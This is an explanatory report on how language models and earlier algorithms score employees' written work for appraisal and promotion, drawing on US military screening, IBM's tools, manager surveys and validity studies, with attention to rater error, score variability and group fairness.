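# Language models as graders of employees' written work: fairness in performance appraisal and promotion examinations

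## How employers judge written work, and how a language model scores it

Performance appraisal is an employer's periodic rating of how well an employee has done the job. A promotion examination is a test, often with essays or case answers, that existing employees take to qualify for a higher grade. In both, somebody reads a report, a self-assessment or an exam essay and gives it a score that affects pay or rank. Some employers now use large language models for part of this reading and scoring. These are programs that have learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and generate text in response to instructions. Here, a rater is the person or program that assigns the score, and a model rater is a language model that scores a piece of work according to instructions.

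### Appraisals and promotion examinations

An employee's direct manager usually conducts the appraisal. Once or twice a year, the manager fills in a form, rating the employee on a few dimensions such as technical skill and dealings with customers, often from 1 to 5 and sometimes from 0 to 100. The employee may have written a self-assessment beforehand. The consequences vary by employer but are rarely trivial. *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, describes appraisals in the British and Italian public sectors as highly important for pay and career advancement.

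Promotion examinations are common in Japan. In *日本企業における人事等級制度と役職昇進制度の実態*, a study of grading systems in Japanese firms, 谷田部 explains that an employee can rise to a higher post, such as section head, or to a higher grade in the company's ranking of its staff. Companies set written papers for both. MURC, a consultancy in the Mitsubishi UFJ group that writes and marks such papers for clients, gives sample questions in its brochure *貴社の昇進・昇格判定、間違っていませんか* (2024). Candidates have to work out the operating profit from part of an income statement and pick the three "pillars" of their company's medium-term plan in a multiple-choice question. For the case question, they describe four changes in the firm's surroundings, two involving its customers in the car industry and two involving its competitors, in 50 to 60 characters each. For the essay question, they explain how a manager can help older subordinates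 to do well, in 800 to 1,200 characters, roughly 400 to 600 words of English.

Graders can mark the profit figure and the multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The case answers and the essay have no single right answer, so they need a rater's judgment, and a language model might be used for this. MURC recommends written papers as an objective way to assess knowledge and logical thinking, which it says interviews bring out poorly, but its sales brochure with client comments is weak evidence for that.

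Promotion examinations can be a legal requirement in the public sector. Tokyo's personnel commission, 東京都人事委員会 (2025), cites the Local Public Service Act, which requires a competitive examination or a selection procedure for promotion to the posts named in the commission's rules. The Act also bases appointments on examination results, personnel evaluations and other proof of ability. In fiscal 2024, 48 of the 366 people who took the main clerical track of Tokyo's management selection passed (13.1%). For that track, the commission's 2019 outline, *平成31年度管理職選考の実施及び同実施要綱の決定について* (東京都人事委員会, 2019), lists a multiple-choice paper, an essay, the candidate's performance rating and two individual interviews, so the decision uses both appraisal and examination scores.

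Essay markers need a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale for scoring the work. 横浜市's *令和６年度実施 論文試験の評価の観点について* (2024) is a short official example from recruitment rather than promotion. It gives the city of Yokohama's criteria for essays by applicants for teaching posts. Markers considered structure, clarity, spelling mistakes and length (at least 80% of the answer sheet), as well as whether the essay kept to the question, grasped its point and stated the writer's own view clearly. They then gave one overall rating. Two careful markers could still disagree, because the criteria don't specify how much a muddled structure should lower the rating of an essay with good ideas.

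### How human raters go wrong

Psychologists have catalogued the regular errors of human raters, and a model rater has to be compared against these. Three of the errors concern how raters use the scale. Leniency is the habit of rating higher than the work justifies. Brown's textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 2* traces it to a wish to be liked or to keep the peace, as when a manager who dreads an angry meeting gives a 4 for work that deserved a 3. Central tendency is the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. For example, a manager who hardly knows a remote team might give everyone a 3. Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters do, as when a supervisor never gives more than a 3 in the belief that low marks motivate people.

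The halo effect occurs when one impression of a person or a work spreads to judgments that should be independent of it. Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, tested it on nursing staff at a health authority in northern Italy. All participants read that a colleague was good at dealing with patients, but half also read that the colleague's technical skills were poor and half that they were excellent. The average rating for dealing with patients was slightly lower when technical skills were described as poor (71.8 out of 100) than when they were described as excellent (75.1). Similar scores across different skills are not always an error, because someone may really be good at everything. Brown calls this "true halo" and distinguishes it from the unjustified kind.

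Anchoring, the pull of a number or opinion seen beforehand, had a much larger effect in the same survey. Participants read the same description of an employee's performance, except that last year's rating was either 51 or 91 out of 100. Those who saw the higher rating scored this year's performance about 14 points higher on average. Some of that difference might be defensible, since last year's score does carry information about a person, but an appraisal is supposed to rate this year's work. Explicitly reminding participants that the old score should have no influence did not reduce the effect. Most of the 602 respondents managed nobody, and the case was imaginary, so the effect may be a different size in real appraisals. Nagtegaal and colleagues also found the effect outside Italy. In their British survey of 1,221 public managers and employees, the mean rating was 69.7 after a low earlier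 rating and 88.2 after a high one.

Managers typically see employees' self-ratings before giving their own. When a multinational financial company temporarily stopped sharing self-ratings with managers, the managers' average ratings fell, according to *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* But the gaps between groups of employees remained, and managers could still see most employees' ratings from earlier years.

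Removing a familiar rating error does not guarantee a more accurate score. According to Brown, Bernardin and Pence found in 1980 that raters trained to avoid leniency and halo did avoid them, but sometimes rated less accurately than untrained raters.

### How a language model produces a score

Severity and halo are patterns in scores, whatever their cause, so researchers can measure them in a model rater just as they do in a person, even though a model does not adjust scores to avoid an angry meeting.

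Scoring begins with the prompt, the complete text that the model receives. It includes the rubric and the employee's work. The work must be in digital form, so a handwritten paper has to be transcribed first, and any transcription mistakes carry over into the score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares two common types of rubric, holistic rubrics, which call for one overall mark, and analytic rubrics, which call for a separate mark on each criterion.

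The employer may add further material, such as a model answer or sample essays with their marks. It may also add contextual cues, which are details supplied alongside the work, such as the writer's job title, past ratings or a manager's comment. Added material can distort the marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models marking physics work either no solution, the official solution or a deliberately false one. The models' marks became less accurate with the false solution.

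The prompt then gives the model a scoring instruction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), in which the work to be scored was a response to an instruction, uses a typical one. It tells the model that it is a "fair judge assistant" and must give an absolute quality score from 1 to 5, written as a whole number after the word "SCORE", with no explanation. The word "fair" may or may not affect the output, and it does not guarantee a fair score.

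The model generates its reply, and ordinary software extracts the score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes a system that does this for practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Twelve models scored each essay on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. When a model returned a score that the scale does not allow, such as 100 on one competency, the software changed it to the nearest permitted score.

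A language model generates each word based on the words before it. If the employer wants an explanation as well as a score, the explanation can therefore influence the score only if the model writes it first. An explanation written afterwards may sound convincing even though it played no part in producing the score.

An analytic rubric needs one more calculation, to combine the separate marks. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a study of hiring, divides each mark by the highest level on its scale and takes a weighted average of the criteria that apply. A mark of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes 0.75. Some systems instead report a probability for every level, and the study then uses the expected value:

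criterion score = (sum of each level × its probability) ÷ highest level

Suppose a system gives level 2 a probability of 40%, level 3 a probability of 50% and level 4 a probability of 10%. The expected level is 2.7, and the criterion score is 0.675. If the system used the most likely level instead, the score would be 0.75. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but near a cut-off (the score at or above which a candidate passes), the choice of method can change the result.

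### Why the same essay can get different scores

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token and then, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives an essay's score a 40% probability of being "71", 35% of being "69" and 25% of being "72", and the cut-off is 70, the writer would pass in about 65% of runs and fail in about 35%.

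In Sunkavalli's experiment, when the same model scored the same essay repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, its scores had a variance of 1,877. That is a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, or roughly 4 out of 100. Scores differed far more between essays, so they were far from random, but four points still matter a good deal to someone near the cutoff.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token, reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a verdict changed on repetition for two small, now dated OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The remaining variation probably comes from how providers run their computers. Servers process many requests together, and the order in which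 they add long series of rounded numbers can differ from one moment to the next. This can change the result slightly, which is enough to change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an unchanged evaluation of AI-written answers, the overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. An employer who checks only that the average mark is stable could therefore miss changes in who passes.

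### Scoring alone, advising and drafting

How much this matters depends on the role the employer gives the model. If the model is the only grader, its score goes straight into the personnel file or the pass list. Yeadon and colleagues note that Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, does not currently allow AI to be the sole means of awarding marks for the qualifications it oversees.

When a model advises, a manager or examiner sees its score and makes the decision. Having a person decide can be a safeguard, but the model's score might sway that person's judgment, much as last year's rating could move a judgment by 14 points in the anchoring experiments. This is an inference, since Cantarelli and colleagues showed their participants no machine scores. If examiners write down a mark before seeing the model's score, the score can't influence that first mark.

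A model that only drafts has no part in the rating. For example, the manager decides on a 4, and the model writes the paragraph that accompanies it. This carries less risk, but the risk returns if a promotion panel or another model later scores the paragraph.

### An example with 200 candidates

To illustrate later findings, suppose a company has 200 candidates for promotion. Each writes one essay, marked out of 100, and the cut-off is 70. Two trained examiners mark every essay without seeing each other's marks, and the average of their two marks, rounded to a whole number, is the reference mark.

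| Examiners' mark | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | 50 |
| 60–64 | 40 |
| 65–69 | 30 |
| 70–74 | 30 |
| 75–79 | 25 |
| 80 or more | 25 |

The examiners pass 80 of the 200 candidates. They pass 60 of the 150 who write in their first language and 20 of the 50 who write in a second language, which is 40% of each group. The company now wants to know whether a model could do the marking fairly.

### What "fair" can mean

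One thing the company may mean is accuracy, or whether the score reflects the quality of the essay. Test specialists speak of validity, the degree to which evidence supports using a score for its purpose, and distinguish it from reliability, which is whether the same work gets the same mark again. Averaging ten runs makes a model's score more stable, but Sunkavalli points out that if the model is wrong about an essay in the same way each time, the average will be wrong too.

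Matching totals are also weak evidence that a model marks accurately. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those marks in reverse order has the right average and spread but ranks every essay except the middle one wrongly. Similarly, a model could match the examiners' total of 80 passes among the 200 candidates, yet pass 20 whom they failed and fail 20 whom they passed. The examiners can also be wrong, so agreement with them is evidence of accuracy but not proof.

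The company may also want to know whether the model treats groups alike. Suppose it passes 64 of the first-language writers and 16 of the others. The total is still 80, but the pass rates are 43% and 32%. A markedly lower pass rate for one group is called adverse impact, whether or not anyone intended it. Adverse impact does not by itself show that the scores are biased, because one group may have written better essays. Here the gap is suspicious because the examiners passed both groups at the same rate.

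Researchers therefore tend to look at errors instead of pass rates. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examines whether a model's accuracy varies with the writer's first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), on a French test, uses three measures: whether the machine's errors are larger for one group, whether they are skewed upwards or downwards for one group, and whether that skew remains among writers who received the same score from human raters. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, its scores for second-language writers might be 5 points too high as often as they are 5 points too low, while its scores for everyone else are nearly exact. Its errors would not be skewed in either direction, but its scores would be much less accurate for second-language writers.

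Finally, "fair" can describe the procedure. Under a fair procedure, candidates know in advance that a model will mark them and by what criteria, they can get reasons for their marks, and someone has the authority to correct mistakes. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, list transparency as a separate concern from validity and fairness, partly because it is hard to see how such systems reach a particular result. A candidate who gets 69 and cannot find out why has a legitimate complaint even if 69 was the right mark. An appeal is of little use to her if it only involves running the same essay through the same model again.

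## Where employers already use AI to score work and personnel records

The best-documented cases of software scoring employees' written records come from the US armed forces, and most of that software is older and simpler than a language model. Surveys suggest that many company managers consult language models about ratings and promotions, but employers publish little about what information they give the models or how much the output affects decisions.

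### The US Army's screening of officers for command

Superiors write regular evaluation reports on US military officers. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, these reports give promotion boards a cumulative record of each officer's performance. The boards are panels of senior service members who read and score candidates' files.

Army lieutenant colonels who want to command a battalion need an invitation to the Command Assessment Program, a round of interviews and tests. A board used to decide whom to invite by ranking the candidates' files, which could take eight weeks. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* describes how Army Human Resources Command gave this step to an algorithm called AutoCSL. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections* confirms that AutoCSL was in use for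 the 2023 season.

AutoCSL is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees into one score. Unlike a language model, it does not take written instructions or a rubric. Its developers trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations, using the senior rater's narrative, a free text of several hundred characters, and the boxes in which the rater and the senior rater each rate the officer relative to others. Each can put only a limited share of officers in the top box (49% for senior raters). Maj. Tom Malejko, the data scientist who led the work, said the team chose a simple model because people could inspect it to see why a file got its score.

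The algorithm scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the human score. This figure is hard to interpret because DefenseScoop does not give the length of the scale. The algorithm ran on a Thursday night. The next morning, the Army's branches, such as infantry and military intelligence, checked the list and could nominate officers they thought it had overlooked. A general had the approved list by about 2 p.m. Army leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions.

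Col. Kristin Saling, who directed the team that built the algorithm, said it had sometimes scored a report more fairly than the human reviewer, for instance when the reviewer was unusually harsh. That is plausible, since a model trained on many reviewers' scores should be less affected by one reviewer's severity, but Saling was judging her own team's product.

In another year, the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list, and staff then had to invite more than 30 officers it had missed. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, who heads Army Human Resources Command, attributed the omission to "the wording that was in those evaluation reports" at a conference in autumn 2025, as reported in Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*.

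Task & Purpose does not give the phrases that caused the trouble, but the likely explanation is that the algorithm learned which phrases usually accompany high scores. If raters in one branch praise good officers in different words, the algorithm will underrate those officers' files even when a human reader would recognise the praise. The branch's vocabulary is then an irrelevant influence, meaning it moves the score without being part of what the score should measure.

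The developers had tried to prevent such bias by keeping officers' branch, race and gender out of the training data and using them only to check the results afterwards. Leaving out branch did not help, because the wording of the reports still differed by branch. A good overall accuracy figure would not have exposed the problem either. If one branch accounted for 3% of all reports, an algorithm could score all of those badly and still be close to the human score on the other 97%.

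The Army retrains the algorithm on newer reports, and according to MeriTalk, wrongful exclusions have fallen to fewer than five a year. That figure probably understates the errors, because people can add back only the officers whose absence they notice. An officer whom nobody in the branch nominates may stay off the list and go uncounted.

Retraining also can't correct a bias in the human scores. Saling said the files of women and minority officers tended to score lower than those of white men. She suggested this might be because more white men serve in infantry and armor, which offer more prestigious commands, but said her team had not yet studied it. An algorithm trained to imitate past scores may reproduce such a gap whatever its cause.

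### The pilot for non-commissioned officers

The Army is testing AI on promotion boards for non-commissioned officers (sergeants of various grades). These boards must rank thousands of soldiers, including many with no realistic chance of promotion. The software checks whether a soldier meets prerequisites such as particular courses or earlier posts, so board members can spend their time on the stronger candidates. Task & Purpose also mentions an Army algorithm that scores evaluation reports.

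If the records are complete, checking prerequisites is less risky than scoring prose, because a soldier has either taken a course or not. Malejko said that people would be able to override the computer at each step, and that the developers had made sure the software ignored names, branches and ranks. The military intelligence case suggests that ignoring branch won't be enough if the software also scores the text of reports. The Army needs further authority from Congress before it can use the system on officer promotion boards.

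Soldiers may have used AI to write some of the reports that the Army's software reads. In early 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR*, the Army suspended VECTOR, an unofficial tool that a non-commissioned officer had built to help soldiers draft evaluation reports and prepare for promotion boards. VECTOR gave no official scores. An Army first sergeant told DefenseScoop that it "would be naive" to think soldiers were not already using AI to help write evaluations.

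### The Air Force's scoring system and its 2026 tests

The research organisation RAND has developed the Personnel Records Scoring System for the US Air Force. The work began with a feasibility study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?*, in which standard machine-learning algorithms predicted the quality of officers' performance from the text of their reports. A later RAND study, *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, used the text to predict which officers boards would promote to lieutenant colonel and colonel.

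In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended the prototype to senior enlisted personnel. The best models combined the text of performance reports with administrative data. Hyde and colleagues call the system a decision support tool. In October 2025 they recommended that the Air Force put it into operation, so it was not yet in routine use.

They also suggest using the system as an "objective benchmark" for comparing raters' decisions. "Objective" is too strong a word, because the system predicts career outcomes such as promotion, so its accuracy measures how well it matches past decisions, including any bias in them. In earlier RAND advice, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) recommended starting with limited uses and only gradually increasing the stakes and the system's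 influence.

In 2026 the Air Force began experimenting with AI for its promotion boards. MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards* reports that David Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted member, said on 8 May that a new AI team was testing ways to automate background work in screening and ranking for both enlisted and officer boards. He said the service was "not letting AI pick" but preparing records so that people could assess them more easily. The Air Force had issued no formal statement about the tests, and Wolfe, in his reported remarks, did not specify the kind of model or the text it reads.

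Software that prepares a decision can come close to making it. If it puts a file near the bottom of a list, or leaves an achievement out of a summary, board members may hardly look at that candidate. Promotion systems also go wrong without AI. Jowers (2026) reports in *‘Hard for everyone’* that the Air Force rescinded 135 promotions in July 2026, and that officials blamed human error and said AI had played no part.

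### Companies that describe their own systems

IBM has been unusually open about using AI in promotion and pay. In Fortune (2023), its personnel chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, described a system that uses past performance ratings, skills, completed training and length of service to recommend employees for a raise or promotion. Managers check the recommendations and can ask the system why someone is missing from the list. The reason given might be that the person lacks a required certificate.

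IBM says its promotion tool, HiRo, collects employees' data and shows managers who has met the promotion criteria, replacing spreadsheets that took almost two weeks to prepare. Keidanren (2026), the Japanese business federation, describes HiRo as an AI agent that also proposes candidates but leaves the decision to the manager. Keidanren reports that the quarterly promotion process fell from ten weeks to six. Screening and recommending employees from personnel records is a different task from marking an essay, but HiRo can still pass on the errors of human raters because its inputs include past ratings.

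IBM's *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* says AI recommends salary increases based on an employee's skills, how scarce those skills are and how long they have been in the role. The manager decides the amount. IBM does not publish how often managers depart from the recommendation, and that figure would be better evidence of human control than the rule that managers decide.

Other employers can buy similar tools. Oracle's *AI Agent Enhancements for Promotion Processes* describes a "Promotion Assistant" that runs on large language models. It suggests candidates based on performance ratings, years of service, company policies and collective agreements. The product note shows that the tool is available, but not how many employers use it.

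### What surveys of managers show

The most widely quoted figures come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. The commercial résumé website surveyed 1,342 US managers with direct reports in 2025 and found that 78% used AI to determine raises and 77% to determine promotions, but those percentages exclude managers who don't use AI. According to HR Dive, six in ten managers used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about their staff. The 77% is therefore about 46% of all the managers surveyed if it refers to everyone who used AI at work, or about 43% if it refers only to those who used it for decisions about their staff.

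These managers mostly used language models. According to The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*, 53% of those using AI named ChatGPT as their main tool and nearly 30% named Microsoft's Copilot. Only 32% of those managing people with AI had received formal training in how to do so ethically.

The survey is much less clear about what the managers did. "Using AI to determine promotions" could mean pasting in an employee's reports and asking for a score, or asking for help wording a decision already made. One answer was more specific, with about a fifth saying they let AI make decisions without human input "all of the time" or "often". *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Law and the Workplace, reports the result with some scepticism ("If a recent survey is to be believed"). Even if the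 true share is much lower, some employees may be subject to decisions made by a general-purpose chatbot that their employer has never tested for the task.

The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) covers a more recent survey by HiBob, which sells personnel software and so has an interest in the results. HiBob reports that AI informs performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%) and pay rises (50%). Among personnel professionals who used AI to review decisions about people, 57% said it had led them to reconsider an employee they had first passed over for promotion. This may benefit those employees, as HiBob suggests, but if the number of posts is fixed, any who are promoted take places from others. The survey also doesn't test whether the second decision was better than the first.

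Drafting reviews seems to be a separate and fairly common use. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026, cites a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway. A third had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, compared with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The fall may reflect differences between the surveys rather than a change in managers' habits. Neither figure measures how many managers let AI choose the rating.

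### Keidanren's survey and principles

Japanese companies report much less use of AI in appraisal. Keidanren surveyed 75 companies between 27 November and 15 December 2025, asking which parts of their personnel work used AI. Thirteen companies (17%) said they used it in evaluation and five (7%) in pay, compared with 25 in recruitment. The respondents belonged to Keidanren's committees on labour and employment, and 47 had at least 5,000 employees, so they don't represent Japanese employers in general. Keidanren lists what companies do with AI in recruitment, such as screening applicants, but not in evaluation, so the thirteen could be scoring employees, summarising their self-assessments or drafting comments.

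Keidanren also reproduces results from an OECD survey of managers about software that partly or fully automates management tasks. In the United States, 83% of managers said their firms had software for rewarding good performance, compared with 13% in the EU countries surveyed and 5% in Japan. For software that monitors the content and tone of conversations, calls or emails, which overlaps with the automated scoring of call-centre staff, the shares were 55%, 6% and 8%. The software need not contain any AI, so these figures can't be compared directly with Keidanren's own. Keidanren suggests that American firms are ahead because they define jobs and evaluation criteria more clearly and have collected more data.

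The report aims to promote AI in personnel departments, but its principles limit how companies should use it. AI should support human decisions, and a person should understand the reasons for its output before making the final decision. In high-impact matters such as evaluation, companies should not treat anyone unfavourably based on AI output alone. They should tell employees that they use AI in evaluation, be able to explain which factors it uses, and name a department responsible for it. Keidanren warns that employees may see AI evaluation as unfair treatment or an exercise of power.

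To limit bias, Keidanren advises companies not to give the AI attributes such as sex and age, to check past personnel data for bias before training on it, and to compare results between groups regularly. The Army's experience with military intelligence officers shows why comparing results is necessary. The principles do not bind Keidanren's members.

### Promotion examinations

There appears to be no well-documented case of a company, police force, fire service or civil service officially using a language model to mark promotion examination essays. Some may do so privately, since companies and the consultancies that mark papers for them have little reason to publish their methods. Tools for this kind of marking do exist. Questionmark's vendor page, *AI Scoring with Proven Grading Accuracy and Speed*, advertises software that suggests scores for long written answers using the customer's criteria.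 A human scorer then reviews the suggested scores.

The closest official example comes from hiring. Diplomatic Academy's *Want to Be a Diplomat?* describes how the US State Department introduced software to score Foreign Service applications, including six essays. The department combined this score with the result of a written test to decide which files went to human reviewers. Officials described the software as "deep textual analysis" based on thousands of essays scored by human assessors. The software is closer to the Army's algorithm than to a language model following a rubric, but unlike the Army's algorithm, it analyzed the candidates' own writing.

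Other cases involve training and practice. *Reimagining Leadership Assessment* (Hsieh, 2026) compared ChatGPT with human scorers in Taiwan's national training programme for future school principals. The comparison was for research, not official marking. In China, the education company Offcn has introduced AI tools that grade essays for people preparing for civil service examinations, Sixth Tone reports. Marks on these practice essays do not determine who gets the job, though a wrong one may mislead a candidate about what to study.

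## Accuracy: do the scores measure the quality of the work?

An employer has to judge the validity of a model's scores separately for each use it makes of them. A high mark on an essay about managing older subordinates is fairly good evidence that the writer can set out an argument, but weaker evidence that she can manage older subordinates. A company that promotes her because of the mark is relying on it as evidence of both.

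In psychology, scores have convergent validity when they agree with another measure of the same thing, such as experts' marks. They have criterion validity when they correlate with an outcome outside the test, such as job performance.

A score that changes at random can't track quality closely, so employers need consistent scores. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and so can scores that match the examiners'. If examiners and a model both favour long essays, for instance, part of their agreement has nothing to do with quality.

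### Perfect correlation, different passes

Most studies express agreement as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, researchers convert each mark into its distance from that rater's own average, in units of that rater's own standard deviation. They multiply the two raters' values for each essay and average the products:

r = average of (rater 1's converted mark × rater 2's converted mark)

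The conversion removes any difference in how high or how widely the two raters mark. Two raters can therefore correlate perfectly and still pass different people. In this example, the cut-off is 70:

| Essay | Examiners | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 57 | 71 |
| 2 | 66 | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| 4 | 74 | 69 | 77 |
| 5 | 88 | 83 | 84 |
| Passes | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Model A always marks 5 points below the examiners. Model B gives 40 points plus half the examiners' mark. Both models' marks have a correlation of exactly 1 with the examiners' marks, but they would lead to different promotion decisions. In the earlier example, the examiners pass 80 of the 200 candidates for promotion, while model A would pass 50 and model B would pass 150.

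The company could solve this problem by passing the 80 highest-ranked candidates instead of using a fixed cut-off. But a high correlation alone does not justify using a model's marks directly to decide who passes.

### The case for model raters

The argument that model raters would make appraisal fairer has three premises and a conclusion:

- Model raters match expert judgment of written work at least as well as managers do.
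- They are more consistent than people.
- Irrelevant information sways them less.
- Therefore, using them makes appraisal fairer.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grade all the image captions in an experiment. This also took a day of programming. Three graduate students cost a total of $6,480 to grade the same captions and took an average of 54 hours each. Savings that large give employers a reason to use models as graders even if the argument about fairness fails.

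### Do models match expert judgment?

Computers could imitate human markers before language models were widely used. In 2016, Michael C. Campion and colleagues published a study of computer scoring using the applications of nearly 46,000 job candidates at a large organisation. According to Purdue University's *Scoring a Job Application*, they examined how well the computer's scores predicted trained assessors' ratings, and showed that the scoring did not disadvantage minority groups. They also expected large savings.

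Software of that kind learns from work that people have already marked. 堀上 and 髙橋 (2020), in *AI(人工知能)採点が示唆する人事管理の課題*, used written answers to a creativity test to measure how much this matters. Machine scores agreed closely with human scores when the software had learned from human marks, and poorly when it had only looked for patterns in the answers. A language model can score from a rubric without marked examples, so the older method's success doesn't show that language models score accurately.

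*From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026, *Personnel Psychology*) provides the most direct evidence on language models. Across two studies, the researchers analysed 744 pieces of written work of the kind that knowledge workers produce. Five models (OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek v3) rated the work, as did human evaluators. The researchers compared the models' ratings, and both individual and pooled human ratings, with the consensus of outside experts. The correlation with the experts reached 0.62 for the more advanced models, against 0.50 for the pooled human ratings.

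The outside experts are an important improvement on Li, Zhou and Xu's 2024 preprint, which covered only GPT-4. In that version, combined GPT-4 ratings correlated strongly with pooled human ratings. That correlation can't show that the model is more accurate than the human raters, because their ratings are the standard. Comparing both with a separate expert panel's ratings can show which is more accurate.

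Pooled ratings are also a demanding comparison for the models, because averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks. But 0.62 is the best result among the five models, so it makes models in general look somewhat better than they are. Newer models did better in the study, and even newer ones have since replaced all five, so today's models may do better than 0.62.

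The gap between 0.50 and 0.62 makes a fairly small difference in practice. Suppose the experts would pass 80 of the 200 candidates, each rater also passes its top 80, and the marks follow a bell curve. A rater whose marks correlate 0.62 with the experts' would pass about 52 of the experts' 80, compared with about 48 at a correlation of 0.50 and an average of 32 in a lottery. The better rater would still fail about 28 people whom the experts would pass, and pass about 28 others in their place.

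Some of those disagreements would come from the experts' own errors. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which scored 200 written descriptions of job tasks, shows how to estimate the effect of errors in the human ratings used as a standard. Four people rated each description, and they disagreed enough that even a perfect measure would correlate only about 0.89 with their average. Correcting for such errors in Li, Zhou and Xu's panel would raise the figures for both models and people, so it wouldn't change which did better.

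The study of job tasks also makes it less surprising that a machine could outperform a person. One person's ratings correlated between 0.54 and 0.67 with the human consensus, while the automated score correlated between 0.75 and 0.81. Each person has idiosyncrasies that the group doesn't share. But agreeing with the consensus doesn't prove that the consensus is right. The raters differed by more than 20 points on average, and the study had no way to determine who was right. The ratings were also of descriptions of jobs, not of anyone's work.

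### ChatGPT and trainee principals in Taiwan

Hsieh used work closer to a promotion examination. In Taiwan's training programme for future school principals, 131 educators with an average of 21 years of service each wrote an improvement plan for their own school. Some counties use marks from the programme when deciding the order in which they appoint principals.

Twelve mentor principals and six outside academics marked the plans, with at least two mentors and one academic for each plan. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of seven dimensions, such as strategy and reflection. ChatGPT received the same rubric with a full description of each level, and 200 earlier reports as examples for each dimension. It had to give its reasons before its score, and each plan went into a new session so that one plan couldn't influence the marks for the next.

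ChatGPT was stricter on every dimension. On strategy, for example, it gave an average mark of 2.97, while the human markers gave 3.92. Its marks also varied less. Neither result shows which marks were more accurate. The human markers may have been too generous, perhaps because mentors had guided the trainees' drafts, or they may have recognised strengths that ChatGPT missed.

To choose between these explanations, we would first want to know whether ChatGPT and the human markers ranked the plans similarly. Hsieh doesn't report that correlation, only correlations between dimensions, calculated separately for the human marks and for ChatGPT's.

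Hsieh reports "inter-rater reliability" of 0.55 for a single human measure and 0.49 for a single ChatGPT measure, rising to about 0.90 and 0.87 for averages. These are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the plans. But the calculation seems to treat the seven dimensions as if they were seven raters. For ChatGPT, the test has 130 and 780 degrees of freedom, which fits 131 plans and seven dimensions (130 × 6 = 780). The figures therefore measure whether plans with high marks on one dimension tend to have high marks on the others, and a halo effect would raise them.

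Hsieh concludes that ChatGPT could supplement human markers, especially by giving feedback, since most of the markers gave trainees a score without comment. That use seems reasonable, but the study offers little evidence for or against using ChatGPT to decide who becomes a principal.

### Leadership simulations and careers

Employers usually want to know how well someone will do in a job, and experts' marks are only a stand-in for that. In *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, Bronkhorst and Becker (2026) therefore also compared scores with people's careers.

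*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system whose development began with written answers by 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs at 283 companies. Each applicant had worked through about 20 simulated business problems and written about 2,200 words. Software sorted the text into 38 groups of related words and ideas, which psychologists interpreted as competencies such as "strategic thinking". Experts then labelled examples of each competency so that a machine-learning model could recognise them in new answers. The system is purpose-built, unlike a general language model that follows a rubric.

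In a new sample of 1,168 applicants, the system's scores had an overall correlation of 0.63 with those of three experienced assessors. Across the study's samples, agreement with human assessors ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. The scores' correlations with the career criterion were 0.51 to 0.54, which are strong results for a selection method.

These results may not be as strong as they look. One sample with career data had 80 leaders at an international manufacturing company. In a group of that size, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.65. Career progress also depends on other people's promotion decisions. If past managers favoured confident writers, a system that rewards confident writing would predict careers well without identifying better leaders. Bronkhorst also works for Evalex, a company that sells assessments.

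Bronkhorst and Becker's system used more of the scale than human assessors did, which they count as an advantage. In Taiwan, ChatGPT used less of its scale than the human markers did. A wider spread of scores helps an employer separate candidates only if the extra differences reflect the quality of the work.

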